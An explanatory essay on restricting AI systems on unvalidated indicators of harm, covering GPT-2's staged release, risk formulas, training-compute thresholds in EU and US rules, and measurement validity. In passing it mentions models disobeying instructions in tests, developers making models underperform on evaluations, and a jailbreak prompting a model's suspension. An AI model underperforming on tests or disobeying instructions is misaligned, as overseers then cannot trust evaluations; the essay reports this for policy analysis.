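# Restricting AI systems on unvalidated indicators of harm

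## What it means to restrict an AI system on an unvalidated indicator

AI developers, and sometimes governments, keep certain AI systems from the public or limit what people can do with them. They often do this before a system has harmed anyone, because an indicator, such as a test score or the amount of computing power used in training, suggests that it might. Most indicators in use are unvalidated, meaning that nobody has shown that they predict harm in the world. Developers and regulators rely on them anyway because they would otherwise have to wait for harm to occur.

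### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 is an early and well-documented case. OpenAI announced this language model, a program that learns to continue a text by predicting the next word, on 14 February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are set during training and make up a model's weights. OpenAI withheld those weights, the training data and the training code. It published a much smaller version, 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review, and code for generating text with that version.

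OpenAI restricted GPT-2 based on the quality of its writing. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described samples that "feel close to human quality" and estimated that about half were reasonable when the topic was common in the training data. OpenAI reasoned from this that people could use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, spam, and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It cited no case of anyone using GPT-2 in these ways. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

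Opinion on OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model split immediately. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had mostly reacted negatively, with some saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

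OpenAI then released the model in steps, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full version in November, while outside partners studied the larger versions before their release. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. By November Cornell had credibility scores for each size, with 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that GPT-2 could generate propaganda after extra training on extremist texts. OpenAI had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and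 phishing, but reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That finding is weaker evidence than it seems. For those nine months OpenAI had released only the smaller versions, so we can't tell what would have happened if it had published the full model in February. The fear may have been unfounded, or the delay may have worked. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to buy time, partly to prepare for misuse. The text may also have still been too unreliable to be useful to spammers, which fits OpenAI's expectation that misuse would grow as the output became more coherent.

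OpenAI could see more of how people used GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, because it ran the model on its own servers from June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. Many of them did so in ways that had not featured prominently in OpenAI's risk assessments, such as promoting dubious medical products or playing out racist fantasies. OpenAI had correctly expected people to misuse language models but was partly wrong about how, and it had built its early detection around the misuses it expected.

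### The chain from indicator to harm

Any decision of this kind assumes a chain:

indicator → dangerous ability or tendency → someone or something that acts on it → harm

The argument for restricting GPT-2 assumed that readers' belief in its samples showed that the model could produce convincing fake news cheaply, that propagandists would use this ability, and that the public would be deceived as a result. Any one of these assumptions could be false even if the others were true.

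An indicator may not accurately measure a model's ability to cause harm. In the Cornell study, a human generated the articles and periodically chose which ones readers would see, to imitate a real disinformation operation. The 72% therefore measured the model together with an editor. That is a fair test of what a staffed propaganda office could do with the model, but it probably overstates what the model could do if nobody reviewed its output. Indicators can also understate the risk. OpenAI found in its work on GPT-3 that existing test sets often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice, so a model could do well on them and still be open to misuse.

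For an ability to cause harm, someone must also use it. Middlebury demonstrated the propaganda, but OpenAI found no group producing it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, say that risk depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, among other things, as well as on a model's abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can reliably interpret a test result unless it specifies the actor it is about. Two laboratories may both report on "biological risk" while one has a lone novice in mind and the other a funded team. If the concern is a tendency of the system itself, such as disobeying instructions in a test, harm does not require a malicious person, but the system still needs the opportunity and the tools to act that way outside the test.

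The action must then do damage, and often it does very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to promote a sham research institute. Their typical posts drew few views, though some of their Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), some posts in one AI-generated batch reached tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the accounts' popularity seems to have mattered more than the text. The stakes are far higher for biological weapons, but according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI abilities raise the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons.

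Sometimes the chain holds to the end. The same OpenAI report on malicious uses covers a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write to its targets and was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. (The estimate comes from the scammers' own messages, and OpenAI could not verify it.)

Even when an AI system's help can lead to harm, restricting the system can fail to prevent that harm. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

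*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts much of this into a formula. For a single route to harm, it comes to

expected harm = s × q × N × P × H

where N is the number of opportunities for attack at baseline, q the additional attack volume that AI makes possible relative to that baseline, P the chance that an attack succeeds, and H the harm per success. The factor s stands for exposure, which depends on how the developer releases the system. The full version adds up several routes. With invented numbers: 1,000 attacks a year, 10% more because of AI, a 2% success rate and $50,000 lost each time give $100,000 of added harm a year under open release. If vetting users cuts exposure to 0.3, the figure drops to $30,000.

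Because the terms are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them causes a tenfold error in the product, and if any term is zero, the product is zero. None of the terms is a test score, so someone has to convert the score into a value for q or P, and there is no tested way to do that with an unvalidated indicator.

### Terms

An *indicator*, often called a "proxy", is something measurable about an AI system that people take as a sign of harm it might cause. The credibility ratings for GPT-2 are an example. The *outcome* is the real-world harm that the indicator should predict, such as voters deceived by machine-written news. A *validated indicator* is one that someone has shown to predict its outcome on cases that were not used to construct it. Blood pressure is a familiar example from medicine, since doctors can measure it in new patients and later count the strokes. Doing the same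 for credibility ratings would require a series of released models and a count of the deceptions each one caused. OpenAI had no such series in 2019, when it described the quality of GPT-2's samples as unprecedented.

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm and *risk* as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. A model that can write phishing messages is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people are likely to fall for the messages and how much they would lose. Most indicators detect hazards at best, but it is easy to treat a hazard as if it were a risk. Koessler and colleagues saw this in how companies set *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards or limits on release. The companies seemed to ask mostly whether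 an ability could cause large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds too strict.

A *false positive* is a restriction on a system that would not have caused the harm. If the full GPT-2 would not have deceived anyone in 2019, withholding it was a false positive. A *false negative* is the release of a system that then causes the harm, as when scammers use a public chatbot to rob people. False positives are harder to detect because no one can observe what a withheld model would have done, while victims of a scam can report it.

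*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. If novices complete six of ten laboratory steps with a model and four with a search engine, the uplift is two steps. The result depends on which tools are used for comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes companies' wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. A model could easily meet both thresholds and still offer nothing that people cannot already get from its competitors.

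*Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds to what existing systems and tools already make possible. A downloadable model that can do only what a free rival already does adds almost none. GPT-2's marginal risk shrank as other groups built copies, and OpenAI cited the spread of such copies when it released the 355-million-parameter version. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a procedure for estimating marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst specifies the threat, works out the risk and the defences that exist without open models, gives evidence of what the release would add, asks how hard that would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. They judged the research available at the time insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most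 evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much risk a model adds, because users may later retrain the model and remove its protections.

### Forms of restriction

A *restriction* is any measure that withholds, delays, limits or withdraws access to a system or to some of its functions. The table lists restrictions from mildest to strongest, but the order is approximate because a long delay may be worse for users than a permanent refusal to publish the weights of a model that anyone can use online.

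| Restriction | What happens | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked topics | The model refuses certain requests, or a safeguard classifier (a separate screening model) stops them | Yes, quickly |
| Vetted access | Only approved people get the system or its riskier functions | Yes, by admitting more people |
| Delayed release | The developer waits, or publishes in stages | It ends by itself; the lost time does not come back |
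| Withheld weights | People use the model on the developer's servers and cannot download it | Yes, by publishing, after which there is no way back |
| Licensing | The developer needs a regulator's permission | Yes, but only as fast as the regulator or the law moves |
| Suspension | The developer or a government withdraws a model already in use | Access can return; interrupted work may not recover |

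Blocked topics and vetted access are now routine. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' safety policies, all twelve include measures of this general kind, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Suspending a model is rarer and more disruptive, because people already depend on it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026 after a report of a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards).

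Most restrictions can be lifted later, but publishing a model's weights is irreversible. METR notes that safeguards on a released model work only while the developer alone holds the weights. A developer can lose that control by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The risk of irreversible release is a serious argument for withholding weights first and investigating afterwards, though it weakens once other groups can build an equivalent model.

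### Unproven indicators, and what they can be used for

An unvalidated indicator lacks evidence that it tracks harm, but it may still be a good one, unlike an indicator that has been tested and refuted. Output length is an example of a refuted indicator. OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk. Even this refutation is limited, because rule violations are themselves only a stand-in for harm. Nobody ran a comparable test of the credibility ratings for GPT-2. Critics in 2019 could fairly object that OpenAI had not demonstrated the danger, but the lack of evidence did not justify calling the model safe.

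How good an indicator has to be also depends on the action it triggers. Koessler and colleagues call training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, so they would use it only as a first filter to select models for scrutiny and some precautionary measures. They would let tests of a model's abilities trigger stronger safeguards or a pause. They consider direct estimates of risk the best basis for decisions in principle, but too unreliable to use that way. A false alarm that leads to another round of tests takes staff time, while one that blocks a release can idle a system that cost billions of dollars, the scale that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives for such decisions, and deprive everyone who would have used it well.

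In practice, closer study often becomes a restriction, because testing delays a model's release if the developer waits for the tests to finish. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* puts the time needed for substantial research on social effects at several weeks, sometimes years. OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 while the public waited for the full model.

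## How indicators are chosen, and the case of training compute

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 months before it received the Cornell credibility ratings. Developers and regulators have since tried to choose their indicators in advance, so that everyone knows which measurement leads to which response. Because they have few records of actual harm, they usually begin with an account of how harm could happen and look for a part of it that they can measure.

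### From a route to harm to a test score

Suppose an analyst worries that an AI system could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The analyst lists the steps that person would have to take and asks which of them stops people today. One candidate is the laboratory work, because experiments go wrong and a novice may not be able to find the mistake. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a test of finding errors in biological protocols for this reason. Developers cannot let novices try to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, so they substitute a harmless test, such as questions about mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures. They then choose the score at which they will respond.

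That last choice is the hardest to justify. In principle, according to Koessler and colleagues, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. Analysts then model the routes to harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make that level the capability threshold. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues would use them to inform the threshold, not to determine it, and in practice developers need some other basis for setting it.

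METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks safety policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. The developer first runs cheap benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). If a model scores below every threshold and had no special training on biological or chemical data, the developer treats it as safe to release as far as catastrophic risk is concerned. Otherwise, the developer runs more intensive evaluations.

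For biology, the template suggests ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols. It lists reference scores of 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for the older GPT-4o. The template leaves the threshold blank, and the developer should fill in a number well below these scores. Basing the threshold on comparisons with people and other models is a sensible way to be cautious, because a model much weaker than those already in public use probably adds little marginal risk. But the comparisons don't show how a model that scores 65%, say, would change anyone's chance of making a weapon. METR acknowledges the gap, calling simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", and even a risky capability is several steps away from harm.

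The more intensive evaluations use tasks that seem necessary for the dangerous ability. The developer has to show that the model cannot do them even after a serious effort to make it succeed, including extra training and access to tools. Failure is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but success is much weaker evidence that the model has it. Similarly, someone who cannot swim a length of a pool will not swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length could not swim the Channel either. The template still requires a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability to add safeguards or halt. Under this cannot-rule-out rule, a model that passes the easy task can face the same restriction as one that has demonstrated the dangerous ability.

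Shanghai AI Lab builds scenarios by combining a deployment environment, a source of threat and an ability that makes the threat possible. "Red lines" mark outcomes that the lab considers intolerable, and "yellow lines" are early warnings that mark scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. Models below the yellow line can be released routinely with monitoring. Models between the lines need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment.

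Shanghai AI Lab assessed 18 language models in 2025 and found none over a red line. Most were over the yellow line for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most were over the yellow line, and it said that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling. Its persuasion tests looked for significant shifts in opinion after a dialogue, in people or in other AI models. Testing on models is cheaper and avoids the harm of misleading people, but a shift in a chatbot's stated opinion may be a poor guide to how a voter or a fraud victim would react. A yellow line that most models cross is also of little help to a regulator deciding which ones to worry about.

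### What makes an indicator convenient

Practical needs shape each of these steps. Developers want a test that is safe to run, cheap enough to repeat on every new version, and early enough to affect the release. Regulators want a result that outsiders can check, and a measurement that is hard for a developer to change without changing the thing it stands for.

All of these are reasonable requirements, but an indicator can meet every one of them and predict nothing. For example, a company's founding year is free to look up, known long before training begins, open to anyone to check and impossible to alter, but it would be useless for predicting whether the company's models will help terrorists. Resistance to gaming comes closest to being evidence of quality, because it can keep an indicator accurate once money depends on it, but only if the indicator was accurate to begin with. Establishing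 that requires comparing the indicator with outcomes, which is the subject of the next section.

Indicators that are easier to measure also tend to be further from the harm itself. A laboratory trial of how much a model helps novices is closer to the real danger than a multiple-choice test, but it takes much longer and needs volunteers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure.

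Training compute is the most convenient indicator in wide use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists six features that make it useful to regulators. It correlates with risk, is easy to measure, and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Developers know it before release and can estimate it before training, outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it, and it rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. Only the first feature, correlation with risk, concerns prediction, and Heim and Koessler call it the most important and perhaps the most controversial.

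### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of such steps in a training run. (FLOP/s, with which people often confuse it, is the number of steps a computer can perform per second.) For an ordinary language model there is a simple approximation:

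training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

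Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Training the sample model would take 10,000 of these chips about 19 weeks at their full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million per 10²⁵ operations, renting the chips would cost about $25 million, not including salaries and earlier experiments.

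The count is less certain for newer designs such as "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models in Shanghai AI Lab's assessment, has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Training a model of this shape on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if we count only the active parameters and 6.2 × 10²⁵ if we count them all. The first figure is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and the second is above it. The first is closer to the number of operations the chips actually perform. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) pointed out that the policies of the time did not specify how to treat such models, and recommended including the compute for every expert.

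People also disagree about whether to count compute used after pre-training, the long initial run on large amounts of text. Heim and Koessler would leave out later stages such as fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular uses. They found that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and that downstream developers repeat it so often that counting it would be impractical. The EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

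### What the thresholds trigger

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What follows | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, if the model can also generate language or images | Documentation, transparency and copyright duties | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; the developer can rebut the presumption |
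| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A published report at release, reports of critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | A published safety framework and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
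| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Licences for exporting the weights of closed models | Rescinded in May 2025 |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of users, so a model below the threshold is not necessarily exempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey of compute rules, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵.

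The 2023 US executive order required companies to tell the government about planned training runs above a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above that threshold.

California and New York have kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but added a test of developer size. Under California's SB 53, the heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the effective date of New York's law. Neither state requires developers to get permission to release a model because of the compute used to train it.

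The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 to control the spread of advanced chips and models, went further. For closed models above 10²⁶ operations, it would have required a licence to export the weights to much of the world. The 2023 order had used the same threshold, but only to require a report. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. The department dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply with most of it. A false positive under the EU's Act means some paperwork and testing for the developer, which can contest the classification. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company with a harmless model would have had to apply for a licence before a foreign data centre could host it, and would have lost the business if the government refused.

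### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler see three imperfect links between training compute and risk, and do not claim that compute measures danger well. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, though some abilities appear suddenly and a few have got worse with scale before recovering. Greater ability tends to mean more risk, though risk also depends on malicious actors and society's defences.

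Errors accumulate along the chain from compute to harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.95 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and ability, and 0.4 between ability and harm, and that the errors in each link are unrelated. The correlation between compute and harm is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.3, so compute accounts for only about 9% of the variation in harm. The last correlation is the hardest to measure, because it requires a record of harms.

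Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder indicators should have less burdensome and more provisional consequences. Like Koessler and colleagues, they would therefore use compute only as a first filter before tests of ability. They add that developers should be able to drop early precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

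The alternatives are worse suited to this first step. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and once it does, its developer can choose flattering tests or make the model underperform. Direct estimates of risk take a lot of work and depend heavily on expert judgement. A regulator who wants to know about a dangerous model before its developer trains it has few numbers to use other than training compute.

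Later tests can correct a first filter's false positives, but not its false negatives if nobody tests the models below the threshold. A first filter can therefore catch many harmless models, but it needs to miss very few dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and look partly to other regulation to deal with them.

### Hooker's objections

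Hooker first objected that no government had explained why it set its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than higher or lower. Almost no model in use in 2024 exceeded either threshold. She accepted that scale makes some problems worse, since larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but these effects were already present far below the thresholds. An argument for 10²⁶ would therefore have to show that something changes near that level.

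She also doubted that anyone could supply such an argument. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but they have a poor record of predicting specific dangerous abilities, which is what policymakers need. Many published laws are based on fewer than 100 models. Some abilities are more predictable than others. Code quality, for example, has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. A regulator concerned about one well-defined ability might therefore do better than one looking for danger in general.

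Her best-known evidence is that small models kept beating large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Llama-3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so Llama took about a fifth as much compute, despite having less than a twentieth as many parameters. Both were well below 10²⁵ operations, so a regulator using that threshold would not have examined either.

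Hooker has a stronger example in the 2023 order's lower threshold for biology. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it by a factor of six, and she saw no sign that such models were clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B had some ability with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as a biological model. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, where scaling laws are less established and data quality matters more.

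Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile. Each year regulators would scrutinise the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combines several measures of risk. That would keep the number of models manageable, and the index could include tests for specific dangers. But a percentile only ranks models against each other. If 200 models come out in a year, regulators will examine 10 to 20 of them even if none is dangerous, and will miss at least 30 if 50 are. The index would also need validating, just as compute does.

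Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay neglects what the thresholds are for. The two sides have fairly similar views on the quality of the indicator, and Hooker also criticises using compute *alone*. They disagree mainly about how much a regulator may ask of a developer based on a weak indicator. Hooker's demand for scientific support is reasonable for a rule that blocks a release or an export. It is harder to justify for a notification requirement, because notification is one way for a government to collect the missing evidence.

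### How compute thresholds have aged

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If the requirement halves every year, a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations can be matched three years later with 10²⁵, the European threshold, and after that with less. Lowering the threshold would cover these later models, but it would also bring in many smaller developers. Meanwhile, chips are getting cheaper and training runs are growing, so more models cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations and 81 would exceed 10²⁶.

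This growth makes the European threshold a worse indicator of the models the Act is aimed at, those that match the most advanced ones, because 165 models cannot all be at the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, developers of less advanced models that pass it will each have to rebut the presumption that their models match the most advanced ones.

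A different problem with a threshold in dollars is that the compute it allows grows as chips improve. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, $100 million would buy four times as much compute after about four years, even though efficiency gains would be a reason to lower the threshold.

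Some researchers favour "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. In METR's template, a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last full evaluation triggers another. Heim and Koessler think the measure is suitable inside companies but not yet for regulators, because there is no agreed measure of performance to base it on.

Developers can also benefit from the compute used to train someone else's model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can keep a capable model below a threshold. The Commission has closed part of this gap. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger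 model it derives from met the test for one.

The compute that a model uses to answer a question is harder to account for. A model can reason at length before it replies, or generate many answers and keep the best, and neither adds to the training total. Ansari notes that the European, American and British regimes all ignore this compute. He suggests, without having measured it, that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that relies heavily on repeated sampling. Hooker cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, as do Heim and Koessler.

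Heim and Koessler would address this by setting the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would. That would cover the lower half of the range but not a twentyfold gain. They also expected such improvements to be gradual and unlikely to let a model catch up with one trained on several orders of magnitude more compute. That may still be true, but a much smaller improvement is enough to move a model past a threshold. Users also often decide how much compute goes into an answer, long after the developer has reported the training run. Even so, Ansari would keep training compute as a preliminary screen.

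GPT-5 is the hardest case for the idea that training compute tracks ability. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5, and it was the more capable model. Yet Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, though this is an estimate because OpenAI does not publish the figures. Epoch attributes the drop to OpenAI getting better returns from additional reasoning training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

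So the reversal may have been temporary, and it is only a small problem for a first filter at 10²⁵. GPT-4 had already passed that threshold in 2023 by Epoch's estimate, and both later models probably did too, so European regulators would have looked at each of them. The reversal is a bigger problem for any rule that assumes more compute means more danger. A threshold set between the two later models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. If models above it had needed an export licence, as under the AI Diffusion Rule, the rule would have restricted the weaker model.

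## How an indicator can be shown to predict harm

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 tests whether training compute tracks ability, but not whether compute or ability tracks harm. Better scaling laws would not settle that second question, which requires a record of actual harm. Psychologists and medical statisticians have worked on this kind of problem for decades, and most of the concepts AI researchers use for it come from them.

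### Kinds of validity

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols. The developer should first check that the test is reliable, meaning that the model would score about the same if it took the test again. Reliability is fairly easy to establish. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes detecting the risks of AI systems by standardised measurement, reports a demonstration on 19 rheumatology cases. Two runs of the same scoring procedure agreed well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 on its two scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement does not show whether the scores track harm to patients, a question the paper leaves to later studies.

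*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The model might have scored 80% because it can find mistakes in experiments, because it saw the questions during training, or because the wrong answers were easy to eliminate. Only the ability to find mistakes would help someone make a weapon. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) stress in *Measurement and Fairness* that construct validity is always a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it with several kinds of evidence. The score should look plausible, cover the whole ability, agree with other good measures of it, and not turn out to measure something else.

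Many AI tests fail on the last of these points. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. People take the AIME, an American school competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on the AIME would therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers.

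A score can also reflect how hard the testers tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum.

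Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as an author suggesting that a design captured what users want. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better.

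*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score predicts something outside the test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, uses the term for whether a score predicts performance in real use. The protocol test would have predictive validity if models with higher scores went on to help more people make biological weapons. A validated indicator needs this property, which is the hardest to check because it requires data on the outcome.

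A check can also fail because it uses the wrong outcome. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that American health-care providers used to select patients for extra care. The providers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted future costs, which are easier to record. Black patients tended to have less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and in one system only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Someone who compared the predictions with later costs could have found them accurate and missed the problem. A developer could make the same mistake by validating a misuse test against breaches of its own rules rather than against harm.

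Agreement between two indicators can be misleading because both may share the same error. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts a new arrest as reoffending, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from another tool based on arrests, because that tool would have the same error. Two multiple-choice biology tests may also agree because both reward memorised facts.

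*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and versions of a system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes it from internal validity, which concerns whether access to AI caused the difference observed within a trial. A good trial might show that a chatbot helped biology students correct a protocol in one afternoon, without showing what the chatbot could do for a funded group working for a year or what next year's version could do for the same students. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about test questions. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real attackers face tasks from outside it.

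An indicator can predict harm without good construct validity. If the protocol test mostly measures general ability, and models with more general ability cause more harm, its scores will predict harm even though the test is misnamed. A regulator could use such a test until developers began training models specifically to pass or fail it.

### Ranking systems and reducing harm

People who propose to restrict AI systems based on an indicator need to know whether it ranks systems by the harm they cause, and whether restricting systems on that basis reduces harm. An indicator could rank systems correctly even if restricting them would not reduce harm.

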